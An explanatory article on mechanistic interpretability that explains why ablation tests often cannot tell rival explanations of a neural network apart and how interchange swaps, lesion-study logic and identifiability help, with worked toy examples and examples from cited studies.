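# Why ablation tests can fail to tell rival explanations of a neural network apart

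## What is a mechanistic explanation of a network, and how is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training produces millions or billions of numbers but no description of the procedure they carry out. Researchers therefore propose a description and test it by interfering with the network while it runs. The most common test is ablation, which means removing one part's contribution and measuring the resulting damage. Two contradictory explanations often predict the same damage, in which case researchers cannot use ablation to choose between them. They can sometimes do so with a different test, the swap, which replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input.

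### Inside the network

A network turns an input into an output in one sweep of arithmetic, the forward pass. A language model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds:

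stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the space of vectors. Its activation is the value or vector it has for a given input. The trained weights are the same for every input. A researcher can overwrite one activation partway through a forward pass and let the later layers compute as usual.

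Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object ("Mary") minus the logit of the subject ("John"). Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the network ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

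### What algorithm, and where

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small does the task by identifying which algorithm it runs and where in the network each step happens, the two parts that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require of any mechanistic explanation. The algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. A set of 26 attention heads carries out these steps. Some of them, active at the second "John", detect the repetition. Four others, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), are active at the last word, where they pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John". The later heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers call such a subset of components and connections a circuit.

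Two different explanations of a network can both be right, for example if one describes whole layers and the other describes single neurons. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in which components carry it out. Such rival explanations are easy to find. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on a logic function and found 85 circuits in it that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

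Outputs alone may never show which of two rival explanations of a network is right. In a toy example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers without error. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both orders give the right sum on every input, so checking its outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

The four S-Inhibition Heads raise the same kind of problem. They might pass on the name "John", so that later heads avoid that name wherever it appears, or they might pass on a position, so that later heads avoid the second name in the sentence, whatever it is. On the prompt above, both explanations lead to "Mary".

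### Three ablations and a swap

In every intervention described here, the researcher runs the network on a prompt, called the base input, overwrites the activation of a component, and lets the rest of the forward pass run. For example, the component could be the four S-Inhibition Heads.

Zero ablation overwrites the heads' output with zeros. The researcher then compares the logit difference with its normal value, and a large fall means that the network depended on something those heads supplied. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the heads' average output as if it were a constant, and zeroing removes that too. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and suspected that the loss of this average was the cause.

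Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, then makes the same comparison. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same structure as the task sentences but three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". In ordinary task sentences a name always occurs twice, so an average over them would have kept that information. They averaged within each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

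Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its activation on a single randomly drawn input, such as the sentence about Anna, Peter and Lucy. The researcher again measures how far performance falls, usually averaging over many draws. The component produces the inserted activation in normal operation, whereas it may never produce a vector of zeros or an average. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends the idea to whole explanations. An explanation implies that some activations can change without affecting the behaviour, so the researcher resamples those activations and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

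Wang and colleagues found the S-Inhibition Heads with a method similar to resample ablation. They inserted activations from three-name sentences and let the change reach only the heads that copy names, and the logit difference dropped. Both accounts predict that drop, because a sentence with three unrelated names doesn't supply the right name to avoid or the right position.

A swap, or interchange intervention, also overwrites the activation with one from another input, but the researcher chooses that donor input so that the explanation under test predicts a particular output. The researcher then checks whether that output appears. In the adding network, let the base input be 1, 3, 5 and the donor 4, 5, 6, and suppose a hidden unit holds the first partial sum. If the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the swap replaces 4 with 9 and the output should change from 9 to 14. If it holds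 the sum of the last two, the swap replaces 8 with 11 and the output should change to 12. Any output other than 14 or 12 counts against both explanations.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with donor inputs that changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The table applies their design to the running example, with the base input fixed as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", so it is positive when the model favors "Mary". The measured values are averages over many sentences.

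| Donor for the S-Inhibition Heads | Name account predicts | Position account predicts | Measured logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no swap) | Mary | Mary | 3.55 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John | −0.99 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Mary | 1.77 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | John | −3.16 |

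In both cases where the two accounts disagree, the position account correctly predicts the winner, but it is incomplete. If the heads passed on only position, the donor that changes only the name should have left the logit difference at 3.55, but that donor halved it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads carry both signals. They fitted the results with a simple sum that weights position at 2.31 and the name at 0.99, with an average error of 7% of the baseline.

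### The same operation, a different check

Resample ablation and the swap are physically the same operation. The researcher records an activation on one input and pastes it into a run on another. In an ablation, the researcher then checks how much performance falls, while in a swap they check whether the output becomes the specific one that the explanation predicts. For example, someone who used the first donor in the table and noted only that the logit difference fell by 4.54 would have an ablation result, showing that these heads matter. The same run also shows "John" overtaking "Mary", which one account predicted and the other did not.

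Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built this difference into *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Both halves of the benchmark paste in activations from other inputs. In one half, the activations are pasted into everything outside a proposed circuit, and a method scores better the less the network's predictions change. In the other half, a method scores well if the pasted activation changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. A competition held on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), also kept the two criteria separate.

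Many papers use "activation patching" for both swaps and ablations, so readers have to check what a given paper compared after the patch. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) object to this inconsistent usage and give a formal reason why ablations are less informative than swaps. In their framework, an ablation study tests an algorithm with a single internal variable, which records whether the researcher has removed the component. That algorithm has no variable that could take the value "John" or "second position". An ablation can therefore show that the network uses some piece of information, but not how it uses it.

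### Two scores

Faithfulness is the usual score for a circuit. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers all of the network's performance on this measure, and 0 means that it recovers none. Wang and colleagues used a plainer version, the gap between circuit and network. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the network's 3.56, which is 87% of its performance, though such scores can shift with the method of ablation, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out.

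Interchange accuracy (IIA in the literature) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base input is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the donor is 30 + 47, which does not. If the researcher has found the directions that hold the carry, the swap should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, a trained search for such directions reached an interchange accuracy of 65% in the best layer, so about a third of the swaps gave an answer that the carrying algorithm did not predict. Ordinary accuracy cannot reveal this mismatch, because the test included only sums that the model normally gets right.

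### When a test is weak

An intervention separates two explanations when they predict different outcomes for it. A test is weak relative to a set of rival explanations if it fails to separate them, whatever its result. For example, zeroing the S-Inhibition Heads is a reasonable test of whether GPT-2 small uses them at all, but a weak test for choosing between the name and position explanations. Swaps can also be weak. The last donor in the table produced the largest reversal of the three, but it didn't help decide between the two explanations because both predicted "John".

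An explanation is identifiable under a class of interventions if no rival explanation makes the same predictions for every intervention in the class. If a rival does, more tests using those interventions cannot tell the two apart.

When two explanations of a network contradict each other, which interventions have outcomes that only one of them predicts? If all the evidence comes from interventions that cannot tell the two apart, what can a researcher or auditor still conclude?

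## How can one ablation result fit explanations that contradict each other?

A network with only four possible input phrases can show how this happens. Suppose it classifies each phrase as positive or negative. The variable s is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and t is +1 when the word stands alone and −1 when "not" comes before it. The output is y = s × t, so the network gives +1 to "good" and "not bad", and −1 to "bad" and "not good". All four phrases are equally common.

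One component of this network, h, holds a single number. Four explanations of h fit the network's answers on every phrase:

- **A.** h carries the tone of the word, and a later step reverses it if there is a "not" (h = s, y = h × t).
- **B.** h carries the finished verdict on the phrase, and the output copies it (h = s × t, y = h).
- **C.** h is always 1, and a later step multiplies it by s and t (y = h × s × t). The network needs h, much as a radio needs its battery, but h holds no information about the phrase.
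- **D.** The network computes s × t elsewhere and never uses h.

At most one of these is right. Each predicts what the network will do when a researcher overwrites h:

| Intervention on h | A: tone of the word | B: finished verdict | C: constant | D: unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, output | 0 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Mean ablation, output | 0 | 0 | no change | no change |
| Resample ablation, average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
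| Swap with donor (s′, t′), output | s′ × t | s′ × t′ | no change | no change |

Under explanations A, B and C, the network copies h or multiplies by it, so setting h to zero makes the output zero, and the network no longer favors either answer. A researcher who sees this result can reject only D.

Mean ablation divides the explanations differently, separating C from A and B. Both s and s × t average to 0 over the four phrases, so the output is again 0 under A and B. Under C, h already equals its average of 1, so overwriting it changes nothing. Resample ablation, which replaces h with its value on a random phrase, gives the same division. The replacement matches the normal value half the time under either A or B, and always under C.

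The three ablations together can therefore identify C and D, but none of them helps to choose between A and B. The researcher probably started with that question of whether h carries the tone of the word or the verdict on the phrase.

### Sixteen swaps

With "good" as the base input, the predictions for the four possible donors are:

| Donor | A predicts | B predicts | C and D predict |
|---|---|---|---|
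| good | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| not good | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| not bad | −1 | +1 | +1 |

With "not bad" as the donor, the output becomes −1 if h carries the tone of the word, because the swap brings in "bad" without the "not". If h carries the verdict, the swap brings in a positive verdict and the output stays at +1.

Four base phrases with four donors each make 16 pairs. A and B disagree on the 8 pairs where t′ differs from t, meaning that exactly one of the two phrases contains "not".

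The same 16 runs also make up a complete resample ablation, but its average accuracy is the same under A and B even though they disagree on individual runs. With "good" as the base, the output is still correct under A for the donors "good" and "not good", and under B for "good" and "not bad", so accuracy is two out of four either way.

The choice of donors matters too. Suppose B is true and a researcher tests A. Over all 16 pairs, the output matches A's prediction in 8, an interchange accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing. But if the researcher collects only phrases without "not", every donor has the same t as its base. A and B then make the same prediction for every pair, so A scores 100% despite being wrong.

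### A constant or an unused part

No choice of donor can distinguish C from D. If h is 1 on every phrase, a swap replaces 1 with 1. Geiger and colleagues note that, more generally, a swap never changes a vector that is the same for every input, although a researcher may still be able to control the network by setting that vector to some other value. Real networks contain neurons whose activations barely vary.

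Zero ablation distinguishes C from D. This matters to an engineer who wants to shrink the network, because deleting h would break the network if C is true but not if D is true.

The damage should be interpreted cautiously because zero is an arbitrary value here too. Under A, B and C, h is never 0 in normal operation. In *The Hittite problem*, Arora compares the researcher to a spy who can tamper with a foreign government's encrypted messages but can't read them. Erasing a message may only confuse the officials, whereas feeding false information to some of them and watching the response shows who passes on what. Arora adds that a network may represent "no information" by something other than a vector of zeros. In the four-phrase network, zeroing a constant h does a lot of damage even though h carried no information.

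Swaps can separate A from B and zero ablation can separate C from D, but a researcher needs both tests to separate all four explanations. Two swaps and one zero ablation on the base phrase "good" are enough. Only B predicts −1 for the donor "not good", and only A predicts −1 for the donor "not bad". If the output is +1 for both donors, zero ablation distinguishes C from D.

In this example, zero ablation has an effect wherever a swap does, but this isn't true in general. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs pairs of inputs for which swapping any single component that carries the decision reverses it, while ablating any single one does not. (The ablations in that paper edit the network's weights instead of its activations.) To see how this can happen, suppose two components each hold +1 on the base input and −3 on the donor, and the network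 decides by the sign of their sum. Swapping one component makes the sum 1 − 3 = −2, which reverses the decision, but zeroing one leaves the sum at +1, so the decision stands.

A researcher who relied only on ablation would conclude that each component was dispensable. Interpretability researchers often attribute such results to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the ablated component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* reports the same pattern in a network with no repair mechanism.

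### Ablation as a switch

Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues use to compare explanations with networks, gives a general explanation of why A and B look alike under ablation. To test an explanation, a researcher first writes it as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The researcher then checks whether interventions on the network have the same results as matching interventions on the model.

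The single internal variable that Geiger and colleagues assign to an ablation study is a switch, Z, which is 0 when the component is intact and 1 when the researcher has ablated it. With the input X and the output Y, that makes a model of three variables. The rule for the output is:

Y = the network's normal output for X, if Z = 0

Y = the degraded output for X, if Z = 1

The phrase X and the switch Z both influence the output Y, but X doesn't influence Z. Only the researcher moves the switch, so it is in the same position whether the phrase is "good" or "not bad". Explanation A has a different structure, in which the phrase determines h and h helps determine the output. B has the same structure as A but a different rule for h. The three-variable model contains neither rule. Under zero ablation, A, B and C all reduce to the same model, in which the output is s × t when the switch is at 0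 and is 0 when the switch is at 1.

Geiger and colleagues model circuit tests the same way, except that the switch records whether the researcher has cut the connections outside the circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under that ablation, but not what the circuit's parts pass to one another.

An ablation can reveal more if the researcher looks at which answers the network gets wrong, and not only at how many. Suppose the researcher overwrites h with +1 instead of 0. If h carries the tone of the word, the network now treats every word as "good", so it wrongly gives +1 to "bad" and −1 to "not bad". If h carries the verdict, the network gives +1 to all four phrases, so it is wrong on "bad" and "not good". Accuracy is 50% in both cases. A mean ablation can have a similar effect if, for example, the reference phrases contain "good"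 more often than "bad". The average tone s is then above zero, so if h carries the tone, the output still depends on whether the phrase contains "not".

Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method of testing a whole explanation by resampling, is a borderline case. Geiger and colleagues fit it to the three-variable model too, because the researcher uses the proposed algorithm only to choose which inputs replacements may come from, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. But in the four-phrase network, that choice is enough to separate A from B. To test A, the researcher replaces h only with its value on phrases that contain the same word. If A is true, h doesn't change and accuracy stays at 100%. If B is true, h is wrong whenever the two phrases differ in "not", and accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy would also stay at 100% if C or D were true, so this test can't show that h carries anything.

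In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) and its causal role (what it does). They recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs and work out what an intervention should and should not change.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to a model's refusal of harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim that effect for the prompts tested, but can't claim to have found the refusal mechanism. The paper compares this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, and only a magnet does.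 Similarly, the three ablations in the table don't distinguish A from B.

### Lesion studies

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for much longer. In a lesion study, they look for abilities that a person or animal has lost after damage to part of the brain, and infer that the damaged region was involved in them. Geiger and colleagues present ablation as the equivalent procedure for neural networks.

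A single deficit after a single lesion is weak evidence even that the damaged area is involved in a particular ability. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, discusses an example from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may not be specific to vision, because the visual task may be easier to disrupt.

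In 1955 Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails a visual task but passes a tactile one, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, does the reverse. A difference in how fragile the tasks are can't explain both results, and it is much more plausible that the tasks depend on different parts of the brain.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks depend on separate parts. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, explain how damage to a single shared resource, such as attention or working memory, can produce one. Suppose that scores on a naming test fall in proportion to the loss of the resource, while scores on a reading test hold steady until 30% of it is gone and then drop steeply. A patient who has lost 25% does worse on naming, and a patient who has lost 70% may do worse on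 reading, though they differ only in how much they have lost. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* goes further, using systematic damage to a simple electrical system to argue that a double dissociation implies little about the underlying structure. Davies takes a milder view, which seems right, that separate parts are often the best explanation of a double dissociation, but researchers have to weigh that explanation against the alternatives, as they would in any other science.

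Even if the inference is sound, the two questions that Teuber's work raised about a region and an ability concern specificity, not what the region computes. Davies calls them localisation (does the ability depend on this region and not on others?) and dedication (does the region serve this ability and not others?). If the four-phrase network also had a component g for checking spelling, a researcher might find that ablating h ruins only the verdicts and ablating g ruins only the spelling checks. That would be a perfect double dissociation, but both A and B predict it.

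For a computer chip, the right answer is known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early Atari console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some other transistors stopped only one game.

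These transistors belong to simple general-purpose circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, and a particular game happens to depend on them. Someone who knew nothing else about the chip might mistakenly call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording allow that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running whole games.

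Lesions can also mislead about whether a part matters. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the birds' song at once, but after permanent damage the song recovers. The measured effect therefore depends partly on how the rest of the brain responds.

### Specific neurons in language models

Researchers can now run lesion studies on language models at a scale impossible in patients. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did each of the other tasks,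 and measured the drop in accuracy.

Ablating neurons chosen for one task lowered accuracy on another by an average of 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains. Ablating neurons chosen for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks from other domains. For formal reasoning, the figures were 32.0% and 3.0%. The results include many double dissociations, and the pattern held in all six models. This is strong evidence that the neurons are specific to their domains.

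The replacement activations came from a slightly altered version of the same problem. Swapping them in would not change a constant neuron, so constants like h in explanation C can't account for the drops in accuracy, but explanations like A and B still could. For example, one of the addition problems is 86 + 15, and its altered version is 86 + 16. The neurons that matter for this problem might hold the second number or the finished sum, and a drop in accuracy is compatible with either.

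Even a swap between those two problems would be a weak test, because bringing in either the number 16 or the sum 102 would change the answer from 101 to 102. A donor problem such as 40 + 16 would distinguish the two explanations. The answer should still become 102 if the neurons hold the second number, but 56 if they hold the sum.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) carried out both steps, ablating first and then swapping. They studied how language models copy text and found two groups of attention heads, which they called token heads and concept heads. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, they replaced each group's activations in turn with their average on random documents. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense exactly. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense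 but could still translate. The separation was similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy word for word. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and had apparently retained the word's meaning but not its spelling.

The ablations alone show that translation depends on the concept heads, but not what those heads contribute. They might supply the word's meaning or the language to translate into, and the model needs both to translate. Feucht and colleagues therefore took the heads' activations from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child", so the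 activations had carried over the meaning but not the output language.

They ran the same test on another group, the function-vector heads, which earlier research had linked to recognising what task a prompt asks for. Ablating these heads also damages translation. But when the researchers moved these heads' activations from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the original word, but into English instead of Russian. The two groups therefore carry different information, even though removing either one harms translation. They aren't fully separate, since in both Llama models tested, the same head scored highest as a concept head and as a function-vector head.

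## Which explanations can each kind of intervention rule out in principle?

Two explanations are equivalent under a set of interventions if they predict the same outcome for every intervention in the set. Equivalent explanations form an equivalence class, and a researcher who uses only these interventions can learn at most which class contains the right explanation. In the four-phrase network, explanations A and B are still in the same class after all three kinds of ablation.

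Adding interventions can split a group of explanations but can never merge two groups, because explanations that disagree about one experiment still disagree about it however many others the researcher runs. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) show that this holds as the budget for interventions grows, where each intervention has a cost that rises with the number of variables it changes.

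An explanation is identifiable if it is alone in its group. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if each of its values implies a different distribution of data. If the data depend on two parameters, a and b, only through their product, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 6. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the product but not of a, just as running a weak test on more prompts doesn't make it stronger.

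*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists three other reasons an interpretability result can be wrong: the sample may be too small, every candidate explanation may fit badly, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about. Standard statistical practice deals with small samples. When several incompatible explanations pass a causal test equally well, the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

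The comparison with statistics is limited because a researcher with access to a neural network already has its causal graph, while statisticians who study cause and effect often don't know which variables influence which. For statisticians, interventions reduce the number of causal graphs that fit the data, as *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) explains, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) adds that the gain depends on which variables the interventions target. In a neural network, intervening on neurons one by one only reproduces the architecture, according to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026). The researcher still has to work out which simpler algorithm summarises the network's arithmetic, and more than one may fit.

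### From outputs to swaps of several components

Input-output tests cannot rule out any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network on the tested inputs. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the ink colour corresponded to the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers differed from shape-based answers in 26% of cases, as often as purely colour-based answers would have. Testing on more pictures of the original kind could not have revealed this, because colour and shape always gave the same answer in those pictures.

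Ablations add information about which components the behaviour depends on, but they can miss components that do the same job. Suppose a network reports the colour named in a prompt, and three of its components each hold a copy of that colour. Three explanations fit its answers:

- **Unused.** The network ignores all three components and reads the colour elsewhere.
- **Vote, first decides.** It reports the colour that at least two of the components hold. If all three differ, it reports the first component's colour.
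- **Vote, second decides.** It takes the same vote, but if all three differ, it reports the second component's colour.

The base prompt names red, and the donor prompts name blue and green. An ablated component casts no vote.

| Intervention | Unused | Vote, first decides | Vote, second decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component | red | red | red |
| Swap one component (blue) | red | red | red |
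| Swap the first and second (both blue) | red | blue | blue |
| Swap the first (blue) and second (green) | red | blue | green |

Ablating or swapping a single component does not reveal that the network uses these components at all. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that counterfactual interventions systematically miss causes that duplicate one another. Swapping two components together reveals the vote. With a single donor, though, the three components hold at most two colours, so two of them always agree and the rule for a three-way split never applies. The researcher needs two different donors to find that rule.

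No ordinary prompt produces a three-way split, so someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to ordinary prompts can treat the two voting explanations as one. Someone who plans to edit the network's activations has to distinguish between them.

### Upstream gates and connections

A swap of one component tests what value the component holds, and leaves open how the network arrived at it. Suppose a component h holds the XOR of two bits, a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two earlier components, u and v, feed into h. They might work in either of these ways:

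- u = a OR b, v = a AND b, and h = u AND NOT v
- u = a AND NOT b, v = b AND NOT a, and h = u OR v

Both arrangements give h the same value on every input, so swapping h gives the same result in both, whatever the donor. The researcher has to swap u or v to tell them apart. For example, if the base input is a = b = 0 and the donor is a = b = 1, swapping u changes h to 1 in the OR/AND arrangement but leaves it at 0 in the other.

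An ordinary swap also changes what every later component receives. If h feeds the output both directly and through another component, g, swapping h shows only the combined effect of both routes. The researcher can instead edit one connection, so that g receives the donor's value of h while everything else receives the original. Wang and colleagues used this method to let a change in the S-Inhibition Heads reach only the heads that copy names.

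Such results can't always be joined into a chain. Changing h may change g, and changing g may change the output, even though changing h has no effect on the output. For example, the output might depend only on whether g is above 4, while swapping h moves g only from 2 to 3. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* identifies this failure to chain as a second problem for interpretability.

Editing a connection still doesn't show what happens inside the component that receives the value. The researcher can divide that component into smaller parts and test those. If they continue down to individual multiplications, nothing remains undetermined, but the explanation is then as long as a full description of the network.

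### Pearl's levels and a network that can run twice

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues apply them to language models:

- **Association:** do certain activations go together with certain outputs?
- **Intervention:** how does the output change, over a set of prompts, when a researcher overwrites those activations?
- **Counterfactual:** in one particular run, what would the output have been if the activations had been different?

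Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching usually provides evidence at the intervention level, but that researchers often describe the results in counterfactual terms. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as going beyond what the method had established.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate a counterfactual with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have answered if layer 5 had held its activation for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the unobserved factors behind what happened, change the variable in question, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks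 a structural model of how the hidden factors interact.

The inference step is hard in medicine because nobody can give the same patient the same illness again and withhold the drug. A doctor has to estimate the hidden facts about the patient instead. For a network, by contrast, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the input as the only outside factor, with no further randomness inside the network, so the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise defines the result of an intervention for one specific input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* carries out all three of Pearl's steps by changing the input and running it through the unchanged network.

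On this narrow point, the case for treating patching as counterfactual evidence seems stronger. The weights are a complete structural model, so rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation shows what the model would have produced on that run with that activation. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random draws. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

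Their other warnings don't depend on this dispute. A patch that changes the answer shows that the patched components are sufficient to change it, but other components may be sufficient too. A result for one prompt doesn't show that layer 5 "encodes location", because a claim about what activations represent needs tests on many prompts.

Pearl's levels can't explain why swaps distinguish explanations that ablations don't, because both interventions belong to the same level. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which interventions they used and which explanations remain equivalent under them.

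### 45,543 interpretations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an XOR network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They found the 85 perfect circuits by running each possible subset of neurons and connections as a separate network. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. A gate matches a neuron if some threshold divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s in the way the gate requires. The circuits averaged 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

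A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how so many interpretations can fit. In some of its 24 interpretations, the two neurons in the first layer compute NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer can then be read as either the OR of those two values or a copy of the NAND value, with the same threshold. The two readings differ only if NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination.

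Swapping in an activation from another input can produce a combination that normal inputs never do, with the NOR neuron at 1 and the NAND neuron at 0. When both inputs are 1, both first-layer neurons represent 0. Replacing only the NOR neuron's activation with its value for the inputs 0 and 0 changes it to 1. The next neuron should then represent 1 if it computes OR and 0 if it copies NAND. The search for gates relied on normal activations, so it counted both interpretations as valid.

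Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry its intermediate steps. They tested two algorithms on the main network, trying different groups of neurons and different ways of translating their activations into 0s and 1s. This search did use swaps and required an interchange accuracy of 100%, but it still found 159 minimal mappings, including at least one for each algorithm. Minimal means, roughly, that nested versions of a mapping don't count separately.

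There are several reasons why perfect interchange accuracy did not lead to a unique explanation:

- **Each explanation faced different swaps.** The score for an explanation comes from swapping the neurons that it names. If one explanation places its variable in neuron 1 and its rival uses neuron 2, both can score 100% without anyone checking what the first predicts for a swap of neuron 2. The network may even compute the intermediate values of both algorithms.
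- **The score covers one variable at a time.** As in the voting network, some explanations come apart only when the researcher swaps several components together.
- **The score compares only final outputs.** The output here is a single bit, so many different internal changes lead to the same answer. Gates upstream of the swapped neurons can also differ without affecting the score.
- **Networks can hold a value in several places.** If a neuron passes its value on unchanged, a swap can succeed at either end of the connection.

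The search over possible translations adds further freedom, since a flexible enough translation can make a poor explanation fit.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, and found that the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to keep the search manageable.

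Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates to be learned rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Perhaps a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. This result is a reason not to extrapolate the growth with size directly to large language models, which perform many tasks.

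Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, so when Méloux and colleagues studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they searched only its small final part. The network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the final part. Combining any of these with the whole of the earlier part gives a valid circuit for the full network, so this kind of ambiguity can occur outside toy tasks.

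### Living with several explanations

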